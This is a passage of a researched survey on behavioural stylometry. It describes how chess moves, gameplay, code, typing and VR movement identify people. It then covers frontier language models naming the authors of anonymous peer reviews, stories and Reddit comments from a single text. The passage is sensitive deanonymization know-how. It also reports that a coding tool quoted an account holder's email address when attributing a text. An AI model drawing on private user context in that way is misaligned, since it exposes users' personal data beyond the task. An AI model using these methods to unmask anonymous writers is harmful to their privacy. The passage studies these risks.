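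A player who uses a second account to try out new openings would be harder to match than the players in the experiments. The experiments split each account's games at random, so the same openings occurred in the query set and the reference set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided individual players' games as White into those that began with the king's pawn (e4) and those that began with the queen's pawn (d4). On average, the embeddings of the two sets were as far from each other as from those of other players, at a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.27.

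### Why were top players harder to identify?

The 408 top-ranked players came from the leaderboards of Lichess and Chess.com, the two largest chess sites, and the network had not been trained on any of them. When given only the moves from move 15 on, it identified 31% of them, about a third of its success rate with amateurs. With whole games it identified 55%, while the simple count of opening moves identified 65%.

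The network had learned only from amateurs, but the strong players' games themselves must have been harder to tell apart. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained another network on 1,813 top-ranked players, it identified just 11% of the 408 from move 15 on. The network trained on 400 amateurs identified 50% of unfamiliar amateurs in a pool of similar size, and both networks had learned from millions of games.

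Skill is one possible reason, since strong players more often find the same good move. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), who trained separate models of ten grandmasters, take this view in *Mixture of Masters*. They wrote that elite styles largely overlap, and that behavioural stylometry had so far succeeded only with large amateur populations. But the top-ranked players' games also differed from the amateurs' in covering all time limits and tending to be faster, so a player's reference games and query games could mix several kinds of chess. The study did not separate the effect of skill from that of these conditions.

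### One set of numbers to imitate and identify

The embedding network can recognise a player but cannot play like her. Omi and colleagues built a system that does both. It starts from a 15.7-million-parameter population model similar to Maia, leaves those parameters unchanged, and adjusts the model's behaviour with small additions called low-rank adapters.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. Changing all of W for every player would take a lot of computation and storage. An adapter instead adds the product of two narrow tables, A and B, so the layer uses W + ABᵀ. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and A and B have 16 columns each, the adapter has 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

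Even small adapters would add up if each player had their own. In the chess model, all players share a set of 32 adapters at each of 24 places in the network, and a player's style vector determines how to mix them. The model divides each adapter into eight parts and mixes each part separately, using one weight per adapter, so a style vector has 8 × 32 = 256 numbers. The same vector controls the mixture at all 24 places.

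Training adjusts the shared adapters and the style vectors together so that the model predicts each player's moves. Fitting the system to 47,864 players took about seven days on one high-end graphics processor, or 12 to 13 seconds per player. Training a separate model for one player takes about 20 minutes on the same hardware, and that model predicts moves at most one percentage point more accurately.

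To identify who played a set of anonymous games, Omi and colleagues give the model a new, random style vector. They then train the model to imitate the player by adjusting only those 256 numbers until it predicts the moves in the games as well as it can. Finally, they choose the player whose stored vector is most similar to the result.

To check that the vectors describe individual players, the researchers divided each of 50 players' games into separate parts and fitted a vector to each part. Vectors from the same player were much more similar than vectors from different players. The vectors also control how the model plays. When the researchers moved gradually from a weaker player's vector towards a stronger player's, the resulting models' win rate against the stronger player's model rose steadily to about half. Omi and colleagues also took players who created unusual danger around the king,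 subtracted the average vector of all players from the average for this group, and added the difference to the vectors of 2,000 other players. The models of those players then created more danger around the king, with modest changes in other respects.

A chess site that stored style vectors to offer its users personalised training partners could therefore also use the vectors to recognise those users under other names. At four bytes per number, each vector takes up one kilobyte, so the vectors of all 47,864 players would fit in about 50 megabytes.

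### Which results can be compared?

Omi and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 players, compared with 54.0% among 41,184 for the 2021 program. The two experiments differ in more than the method, so the method may not account for all of this large difference.

| Method | Players to identify | Pool | Moves used | Query games | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game embeddings | 578, none in training | 2,844 | From move 15 | 100 | 86.0% |
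| Game embeddings | 578, none in training | 2,844 | All | 100 | 97.9% |
| Game embeddings | 41,184, some in training | 41,184 | From move 15 | 100 | 54.0% |
| Style vectors | 10,000, all in training | 47,864 | All | 100 | 94.4% |
| Style vectors | 10,000, none in training | 10,000 | All | 100 | 87.6% |

The 94.4% figure includes openings, the easiest part of a game to identify someone from, and covers only players whose games helped train the model, whereas the 54.0% figure excludes openings and covers many players whose games were not used in training. Omi and colleagues give no result for later moves alone, so these figures don't show which method is better at recognising how people decide in unfamiliar positions.

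The two methods can be compared directly on the 400 players from the earlier work on personalised models. With 100 whole games, the embeddings identified 99.5% of them and the style vectors 99.8%, a difference of about one player. The simple count of opening moves did almost as well, so the test is too easy to rank the methods.

The results for strangers are more informative. Both systems had learned from the same 400 players, and both tests included openings. Style vectors identified 87.6% of strangers in a pool of 10,000, while embeddings identified 79.1% in a pool of 2,844. The style-vector system did better in a pool more than three times as large, so it probably learns more from a small number of training players, although the two tests used different strangers.

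### Imitation from twenty games

Fitting a style vector takes around 100 games. Maia4All, the method of Tang and colleagues described earlier, needs only about 20 because it uses recognition as a step towards imitation. Its network for finding similar prototypes learned by identifying which of 1,100 well-documented players had made a set of moves. A new player is not one of the 1,100, but the network's answer shows whom she resembles, which gives her own model a starting point.

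Starting from similar players provides much of the benefit. Before any fitting to the new player's moves, a model that started this way predicted 51.7% of them correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model that started from her rating alone. After fitting, the two models predicted 53.2% and 52.5%.

The matching network can also name people directly. From about 20 games, without the first ten plies, it identified 89% of players among the 1,100. All of them were in its training data, so this figure does not measure how well the method would recognise players outside that data.

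A model can get worse at predicting a player's individual moves while getting closer to their play overall. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues gave their models of twentieth-century champions the ability to look ahead before moving, the share of moves predicted correctly fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. But the difference between the models' overall distribution of moves and the real players' shrank from 0.141 to 0.101, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by only 0.046 on average, so the models were still easy to tell from the people. The researchers caution that looking ahead may simply have smoothed the distribution.

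### Eight grandmasters who played each other

In *Amadeus*, Hanna tested whether models of individual players can reproduce what happens when those players play each other. The study used the same eight elite grandmasters as the likelihood test described earlier. Hanna withheld from the training data all 1,609 games they played against one another.

The study compared two kinds of personalised model. One, described earlier, gives the general model 128 learned numbers in place of the player's rating. The other uses 32 learned numbers to re-rank five plausible moves chosen by the general model. For each of the 28 pairs of grandmasters, Hanna had the two players' models play 10,000 games and compared the openings with those in the real games by total variation distance. This distance is 0 if every family of openings is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets have no opening family in common.

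Hanna then tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players. With the re-ranking models, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other. Its distance was 0.437, compared with an average of 0.580 over all assignments. Each pair had only 25 to 131 real games, and samples that small would produce a distance of about 0.32 even if the models were perfect.

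This calculation can identify a whole group from the games its members play among themselves. If eight anonymous accounts belonged to these grandmasters, it could identify all eight at once. The task was easier than choosing among 40,320 possible assignments sounds, because there were only eight candidates and any method that recognises each of them separately also finds the one correct assignment. The likelihood test had already recognised each of them with both kinds of model.

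The result also depends on comparing openings. When Hanna compared wins, draws and losses instead, the correct assignment of the re-ranking models ranked 8,096th. For the models that replace the rating, the correct assignment ranked 143rd on wins, draws and losses but only 1,789th on openings. Since 143rd is still in the best 0.4%, the results of games contain some information about who was playing, though part of that may be relative strength.

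*Amadeus* and the 2021 results for top-ranked players are compatible. Eight grandmasters can be told apart when the openings are available, but picking one out of 2,157 from later moves is much harder.

### Games played with the hands

Omi and colleagues also applied their method to Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. The model receives the positions and speeds of both cars and the ball, and predicts the player's controls, such as steering, acceleration and jumping. It predicted all the controls correctly at 53.1% of moments without personalisation and 56.1% with it. This gain is smaller than in chess, but they could still use the style vectors to identify 86.7% of 1,000 players from a pool of 2,000. All 2,000 had contributed to the training data, and each query set contained 100 five-minute games, or more than eight hours of play.

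Companies that run competitive games can use such methods to verify that an account's owner is the one playing, because some players sell their accounts or pay stronger players to raise their rank. Yuen, Thomson and Don (2020), in *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2*, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the same person had played two matches of Dota 2, a team strategy game. They got the best results by combining mouse movements, match statistics and strategy.

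*Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (Zhang, 2026) did the same for the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 and tested only players who were absent from the training data. The program compares two matches using a learned summary of short combat sequences and 245 measurements, such as how much a player slows down in the quarter of a second before a shot. The most useful measurements concerned aiming and other fine movements. Players can change which weapons they buy much more easily than how their hand corrects an aim.

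Zhang reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.926 for ordinary players and 0.956 for professionals. The AUC is the probability that two matches by the same person score higher than two matches by different people. Comparing a new match with ten earlier ones from the account, instead of one, raised the AUC for ordinary players to 0.982.

These numbers measure something different from the accuracies in chess, though they look similar. With an AUC of 0.982, a random stranger scores higher than the real owner 1.8% of the time. That is good enough to flag a suspicious account for review, but in a search through 10,000 accounts for a given player's account, about 180 strangers would on average score higher than the right person.

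## Do code, typing and body movement identify people too?

Programmers, typists and people in virtual reality have far more freedom than a chess player, who chooses from a few dozen legal moves. That freedom gives them more ways to differ but makes their behaviour harder to compare. Most of the programs that identify them return only a name or a similarity score, and cannot write code, type or move like the person they recognise.

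### Layout, words and syntax trees

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, studied solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. All contestants solve the same problems, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by what their code does. The main test covered 250 people who had solved the same nine problems in C++. The classifier was trained on eight solutions by each person and then tested on identifying who wrote each remaining solution.

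It used three kinds of feature. Layout features describe spacing, such as whether someone indents with tabs or spaces. Lexical features are mostly counts of words and symbols, including the names people give their variables. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit inside one another. Take the line

if (x < 0) return 1;

Its tree has a node for the "if" with two branches below it, one for the comparison and one for the "return". The researchers counted how often each pair of directly connected nodes occurred. Someone who stores the answer in a variable and returns it at the end produces different pairs, even if the function does the same job. Reformatting the code or deleting its comments does not change these counts. The pair counts were the most informative features, and in most cases they worked about as well alone as the full set.

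The 250 programmers' files produced about 120,000 features. To reduce this number, the researchers calculated each feature's information gain,

IG = H(A) − H(A|M),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the author, measured as entropy, and H(A|M) is the uncertainty left after one learns the value of feature M. This is the mutual information from the analysis of chess moves, applied to one feature at a time. Only 928 features had a gain above zero. About 55% of them were lexical, 44% syntactic and 1% layout.

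A random forest of 300 decision trees then picked the author. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features and outputs a name, and the forest returns the most common name. It correctly identified the author of 95% of the files in the main test and 93% in a pool of 1,600 people, again with nine solutions each. The larger pool mixed contests from several years, which probably made the task easier, because code written for different problems differs in function as well as style.

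Better programmers were easier to identify. On seven easier problems, accuracy was 96% among 62 people who had also solved seven harder ones, and 91% among 62 people who had solved only the easier ones. For the first group, accuracy rose to 99% on the harder problems. In chess, stronger players were harder to identify, probably because they often agree on the best move, whereas a hard programming problem can have many good solutions. The stronger programmers also wrote slightly longer programs, which gave the classifier more evidence.

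### Programs without their source code

Most commercial software and most malware reaches other people only in compiled form. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and discards the comments, the layout and many of the names. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) tried to recover the programmer's style from compiled programs. They used disassemblers, which list a program's machine instructions, and a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, and they built syntax trees from the reconstructed code. A random forest with only 53 features identified 96% of 100 contestants, 83% of 600 contestants, and 65% of 50 people whose programs came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

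The contest figures have not replicated well. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, using the original software and a similar dataset. They got 63% with 100 people. With 20 people they got 82%, compared with 99% in the original study.

They also found that part of their 82% accuracy had nothing to do with style. One of the disassemblers treated the whole file as instructions, including the parts that store text and other data. The compiler had stored the name of each source file there, and in this dataset the file names contained the contestants' usernames, so the classifier could sometimes identify a contestant from the username. Ali and colleagues examined 33 influential features from this tool and traced 29 to misread data, including six to file names. When they restricted the tool to the real instructions, accuracy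 among 20 people fell from 82% to 68%. It fell further, to between 54% and 57%, for programs that the compiler had optimised to run faster or take up less space.

With 20 people, random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so some style seems to survive compilation. Ali and colleagues did not have the original data, so they could not tell how much the same error had contributed to the 96%. They may also have used different contestants and problems, and they kept 200 features because 53 gave poor results.

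### From contests to classrooms and real projects

Contest code is unusually good for identifying authors because contestants are experienced, work alone and write many complete programs. Yemets and Horváth (2026) compared contest code with coursework from a technical university in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model already trained on a large collection of code, to identify the author of a file. They tested it only on tasks for which the training data did not include that author's solutions.

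| Material | People | Files per person | Top-1 accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, most active people | 1,000 | Many | 70.7% | 0.1% |
| Contest, 2022 | 636 | 10 | 27.9% | 0.16% |
| Contest, 2018 | 1,000 | 10 | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| Coursework, set tasks | 690 | About 3 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | About 3 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Three short programs per student is very little to learn from, but adding files improved accuracy much less for students' code than for contest code. Going from 5 to 15 files per student raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 7.8%, while going from 5 to 13 files per contestant raised it from 53.5% to 93.7%. Students are beginners whose habits are still changing. They follow the same examples, sometimes start from the same template and may copy from one another.

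The chance-level results probably understate how much the coursework reveals. In an earlier run with 100 students, the same method reached 11.3% on open projects. Adding candidates makes identification harder but cannot remove a signal from a student's files, so the drop to chance suggests that the model failed to learn in the larger experiment. Its error on held-out files rose throughout training, which is typical when a model memorises its examples. In a Python course with 500 students, the best of several other models identified 37%.

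CodeBERT also did much worse with ten contest files per person than the random forest had done with nine. The datasets differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that a larger, newer model does not guarantee accurate identification when there are few examples of each person's work.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven language models on code by 463 developers and found that pieces shorter than 200 tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) carry too little evidence to identify who wrote them. On LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems, accuracy was 64% for C++ and 94% for C#, although the dataset had far more C++ code. The number of candidates could explain much of the difference, because the dataset contains 142 people who wrote C++ and only four who wrote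 C#, so recognising the language rules out nearly every candidate for a C# file. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of C++ solutions to the same problem.

The strongest recent evidence from everyday programming concerns verification. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) used 398,505 changes made by 4,474 developers over 21 years to Linux, the open-source operating system. For each change, a network takes the changed lines and the short message explaining them and produces an embedding. The network is trained in much the same way as the chess program that recognises players.

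Ravich and Fire tested the network on 672 developers who were not in the training data. It achieved an AUC of 0.93 at judging whether two changes came from the same developer. The messages alone gave almost the same result, and the code alone gave 0.91. Code alone fell further behind on small changes, where a few edited lines reveal little about who wrote them. Developers often work on the same part of Linux for years, so the network may be partly recognising the subject of the work rather than the developer's style. To limit this, the training procedure can compare developers within one part of the system.

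The system is meant to catch attackers who submit code under somebody else's name. In 2021 an attacker added two malicious changes to the programming language PHP under the names of two of its developers. Without further training, the system ranked 26,680 changes by how unusual each was for its supposed author, and both malicious changes were in the top 1.03%. A reviewer working down the list would still have had to read around 270 harmless changes to find both.

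### What remains when AI writes the code?

AI models have recognisable styles of their own. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 language models and trained a classifier that identified the right model in 88.5% of cases. Removing comments and shortening names did not prevent this. If a programmer accepts such code unchanged, a classifier may well detect which model she uses, but the code contains little that could identify her.

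Recognising a model's style takes training. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether they had written a given piece of Python. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the model's own code and on other models' code, so that a model gained nothing by always giving the same answer. The scores ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-5 never claimed to be the author.

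When a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, it usually chose the longer, better-documented one. Models that write long solutions therefore seemed to recognise their own work, while those that write short ones did worse than chance. In another test, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified which of two solutions came from Claude Opus 4.6 only 7.8% of the time. It could tell the two styles apart but swapped the names, perhaps because it associated Claude with well-documented code.

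Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations, and gave local variables neutral names. The accuracy of most of the models' answers fell to about chance. A simple trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's solutions from another model's in 93% to 96% of pairs, so the code evidently contained a signature that the language models did not use when asked directly. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five, and newer models may do better. The experiment did not include code written by people, so it cannot show whether a chatbot could name a programmer. But a chatbot's failure to do so would be poor evidence that the code is anonymous.

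Much AI-assisted code mixes the programmer's work with the AI's. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) analysed records of people working with and without AI, and found that writers kept AI-generated prose almost word for word but programmers heavily reworked AI-generated code. The AI's contributions arrived in bursts that far exceeded the person's usual pace, so a detailed record of the work can help separate the two, but the finished file does not contain that record.

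*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-written code in public projects was close in structure to comparable human code. It had more comments, and developers added it in smaller changes that needed more corrections later. The study looked at averages across many people, which don't show whether users of the same assistant produce nearly the same code. That uniformity would protect them from identification. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* describes AI-generated code as uniform and stripped of personal habit.

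None of these studies measured how accurately a classifier can identify programmers who use AI heavily. Yemets and Horváth report similar accuracy for contests before and after language models came into use, but their contest archive ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. It therefore provides little evidence about people who now leave whole tasks to an AI agent. These people still give instructions, make corrections and choose what to accept. Those choices and messages could help identify them too, but usually only the company that provides the assistant has a full record of them.

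### The rhythm of typing

Keystroke dynamics identifies people by when they press and release keys. Suppose someone types "the" and the computer records these times, in milliseconds:

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time to next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| h | 130 | 210 | 80 | −20 |
| e | 190 | 280 | 90 | – |

The hold time is how long a key stays down. The flight time is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. It is negative here between "h" and "e" because the typist pressed "e" before releasing "h", as fast typists often do. Three letters give five numbers (three hold times and two flight times), and a sentence of 50 characters gives 99.

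A program that checks a fixed password can compare these numbers one by one. With free text, the two samples contain different words, so the program needs a description of typing that doesn't depend on the words. *TypeNet* (2020) computes one with a recurrent neural network, which processes the keystrokes in order and updates a running summary after each. The researchers trained it on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people. During training, two identical copies of the network each process one sample and learn to give samples from the same person similar embeddings. Like the chess program, TypeNet works on people who weren't in its training data.

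Researchers usually score such systems by the equal error rate. A verification system can accept a stranger or reject the right person. A stricter threshold makes the first mistake less frequent and the second more frequent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both are equally common, and lower is better. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2021) points out that real systems would seldom use that threshold. A bank, for example, would rather inconvenience some customers than let in a thief. The measure is still convenient for comparing systems.

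TypeNet's equal error rate was 4.8% when it compared a sample of 50 keystrokes with five earlier samples from the same person. The rate hardly changed when the number of people tested rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But each test checked only one claimed identity. At that error rate, a search through all 100,000 people would also match about 4,800 strangers.

The test was also easy because the data came from an online typing test in which each person copied 15 sentences in one sitting, so one person's samples normally shared a keyboard, a chair and a mood. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* trained models on some typing sessions and tested them on a later one, and its best model still had an equal error rate of 3.9%. This is some evidence that typing rhythm lasts beyond a single sitting, although the two studies used different data, so their figures are not directly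 comparable.

Later networks improved on TypeNet. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) reports considerably lower error rates on the same data with the same procedure. In 2023, the Keystroke Verification Challenge used roughly tweet-length samples from more than 185,000 people. The best entry had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones.

These error rates are low enough for a second check on a login or for narrowing a list of suspects, but a sentence of typing alone isn't enough to pick one person out of a large population. Keystroke timings are also harder to obtain than moves or code, because a published post doesn't contain them. Someone has to record them as the author types, which a website or an app can do.

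### Head and hands

People can recognise one another by movement alone. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) cites a 1977 experiment in which six people watched recordings that showed only eight moving points attached to a body. They recognised their friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six.

Virtual-reality equipment usually tracks only the head and two hands, but it does so very precisely and many times a second. The 2023 study used recordings of 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks with a virtual sword in each hand. The program summarised the positions and rotations of the head and hands around each cut, using statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean. It then used decision trees to identify the player from these statistics and combined the results over many cuts.

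After training on five minutes of movement from each player, the program identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of play and 73% of the time from 10 seconds. The chess program from 2021 was much less accurate on a smaller pool of players, even with a hundred games from each.

Part of the reason is that three tracked points reveal the shape of the body. The headset's height shows roughly how tall someone is, and the furthest positions of the hands show how long her arms are. Earlier researchers had used a larger number of motion sensors to reconstruct people's skeletons. Two players of the same height may still differ in how far they swing and how quickly they recover from a cut.

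The test was closed-world, and everyone played the same game. People are easier to compare when they make similar movements, just as programmers are when they solve the same contest problems. Someone sitting in a virtual meeting moves differently, so the way she cuts blocks in the game is little help in recognising her there, although her height would still help if she stood up.

### Body, habit and decisions

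The signatures in these traces have different origins, and most traces mix them.

| Trace | From the body | From habit | From decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Height, reach, strength | Practised gestures | Where to go, what to aim at |
| Typing | Size and agility of the hands | Which finger presses which key | What to write and correct |
| Code | Hardly anything | Layout, names, comments | How to structure a solution |
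| Chess | Hardly anything | Memorised openings | Moves in unfamiliar positions |

A signature that comes from the body should last longest and be the hardest to change. An adult's height, for example, stays the same across games and accounts. Typing depends on both the body and the equipment, so an injured finger or a new keyboard can suddenly change it.

Habits can last for years when people have no reason to change them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 programmers' contest solutions from 2012, tested it on one solution by each from 2014, and found that it identified 24 correctly. The researchers matched people by username and country, so they could not be certain that the 2012 and 2014 programmers were the same people. Two years is also a short part of a career, and students' habits change faster.

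Many habits are easy to change once someone knows about them. A formatting tool can change a programmer's code layout in a second, and a chess player can learn a new opening in a week. Typing rhythm is harder to change because it consists of hundreds of small movements that people don't consciously control.

A programmer can rename every variable in a file without understanding it, but to structure the solution differently she has to find another solution that works. In the experiments with 62 programmers, syntactic features alone identified 96%, and all the other features together identified 89%. But decisions like this are now the easiest part to hand over. A chess player can copy a computer's moves and a programmer can accept an AI's code, and the moves or code then reveal little about how that person decides. The programmer still types her own instructions to the AI, so a site that records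 keystrokes could recognise her even if the code no longer identifies her.

People's decisions also identify them only when others might decide differently. A very short coding exercise may have one obvious solution that everyone writes. This is one reason accuracy in one setting doesn't reliably predict accuracy in another, even for the same kind of trace.

### Recognition without imitation

The random forests, TypeNet and the virtual-reality program cannot produce behaviour. The code models come from a family that includes text generators, but Dipongkor and colleagues, and Yemets and Horváth, gave them a new final layer that outputs a name. Their results therefore do not directly show that a model that imitates a programmer can also recognise her.

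They do show that such a model would have something to learn, because identifying people and predicting them are linked in code as they are in chess. A coding assistant that adapted fully to one programmer would learn the names she chooses and the structures she prefers, which are the features that identified the contestants. Comparing how well several such assistants predict an unsigned file would then be the same test as comparing how well personalised chess models predict unsigned games.

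The Rocket League model from the previous section both imitates people and identifies them by how they use their hands to control the game. It needed hours of play from each person, whereas the virtual-reality recogniser needed less than two minutes, partly because virtual-reality data is richer. For example, it reflects a person's height, which a game controller does not record.

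## Can general-purpose language models name the writer of a text?

The programs described so far needed labelled samples from every person they were meant to recognise. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, have trained on much of what people publish online, often with the author's name attached. The best can now name the writers of many unsigned texts without being given writing samples, a list of candidates or special training. They rarely identify people who have published little.

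### A hundred thousand blogs

Until 2012, studies that relied on style alone had distinguished about 300 people at most. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to do so with 100,000. They removed three random posts from one blog in a large collection and had a program look for their source. The program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals and the number of words that occur only once. Some of the numbers described the grammatical structure of sentences. To keep the subject of the posts from influencing the result, the researchers removed signatures, and the only individual words they counted were function words.

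The program picked the right blog 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its first 20 guesses 35% of the time. With one post instead of three, it was right about 7.5% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts. Narayanan points out in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that an investigator can check a shortlist of 20 by hand, using clues the program did not use, such as the topic or the writer's location.

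Someone who signs a cooking blog may write anonymously about politics. To test this harder case, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs listed on the same person's Google profile. Given one blog, the program picked out its pair from among 99,999 blogs about 12% of the time. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, also found that the best methods did worse when the signed and unsigned texts came from different kinds of site. Ma, Le and colleagues, in *CROSSNEWS*, attribute the problem to topic and genre, which affect authorship models differently in different kinds of text.

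Early attempts with language models still needed a reference set. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system around GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Given an unsigned news article, the system searches the web for journalists who might have written it, then compares the article with their other work. In a test on 1,000 articles, its list of 20 suspects included the true author for 1.2% of them, and a list of 100 did so for 21.1%. When the researchers added a database of articles by a large pool of journalists, these figures rose to 78.1% and 93.1%. Without the database, the complete procedure scored zero on the full test set.

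### One text and one prompt

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, got very different results with newer models. Their prompt contains one text and asks the model to name its human author as precisely as possible, even if unsure. The model lists the clues it noticed, with quotations, explains which were decisive, and gives a name and a confidence level. It has no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing.

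The researchers sent the prompts to the models through the companies' programming interfaces, because chat and coding applications can add personal details about the user to them. In an early trial, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written.

A model could also pass such a test by recalling the name, if its training data included a copy of the text that named its author. Desai and colleagues tried to rule this out by using texts whose authors had never been publicly identified and texts that had only just appeared.

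The largest set has 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 3,342 reviewers wrote anonymously, and the conference never published the reviews. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the study, had access because he had helped run the conference. He did this part of the study alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews. Six researchers, four of whom co-wrote the study, contributed another 398 of their own unsigned reviews.

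The public texts were 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All of them appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so that model cannot have trained on them. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten days after the collection ended. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but developers sometimes use more recent material in the later stages of training. The ICML reviews avoid this problem because the reviewers' names were not public.

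The researchers removed direct clues such as bylines, acknowledgements and email addresses. They also left out Reddit comments that contained the writer's username or linked to a personal page. They kept references to the writer's own earlier work, and these references affected the results.

### How often were the models right?

The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person or, for Reddit texts, the right username. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

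| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Contributed reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
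| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text. It scored 55.5% on the ICML reviews when shortened first names and missing middle names were accepted, and 50.2% when only exact matches counted. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five that anyone can download and run, was far behind.

ICML published a list of 3,672 of its reviewers, which someone trying to unmask a reviewer could use. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 this list raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the list, so the model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have identified. The 2021 chess program reached 86% with 2,844 candidates, but it needed a hundred games from each player, while Fable 5.2 had a single review, though a review contains much more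 varied information about its writer than a game of chess.

The lower figures for journal reviews are partly due to AI-generated text. Pangram, a program that detects such text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models correctly named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39.3% of the other 789. Reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may also be less well known, so the AI's prose may not account for the whole difference.

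The models could often identify which company's AI had written a text. In a separate test on stories, news articles and opinion pieces, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for at least 97% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For texts from eight other companies' models, the best result was 35%.

On Reddit, success varied between communities. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ forum but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. A few very active people write many of the comments, so the share of people at risk is smaller than the share of comments whose author the model named. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. These names were usernames rather than legal names, although many people reveal enough under one username for others to work out who they are.

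Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Reddit comments stayed between 29.9% and 31.1% over five runs. It was right all five times for 25.0% of comments and wrong all five times for 63.2%, so the results did not depend on lucky guesses.

Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Each model ran at its default reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering, and Fable 5.2's default was higher. This probably explains little of the difference, because raising Opus 5.5 to the same level increased its accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.0% in a test on accounts it was at least somewhat familiar with.

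Zhang and Zhang's system used an older model, but it also had to identify journalists, whose editors rework their articles and who often cover the same events as many colleagues. Nobody has run both methods on the same texts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over their results comes from the models.

### Who can be named?

A chess program compares an anonymous player with a reference set that the attacker supplies. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the language model's only possible reference set was what it had retained from its training data, so people with little writing in that data were nearly safe from being identified.

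The researchers counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same community over twelve months. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 2% of comments by people with no such activity, 13% by those with 1 to 50 contributions, 54% by those with 201 to 500, and 69% by those with more than 500. For stories, the researchers counted the ratings each author's books had received on Goodreads, a website for readers. The model named the writer of 4% of stories by people without a Goodreads profile, 50% by those with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 stories by those with more than 10,000.

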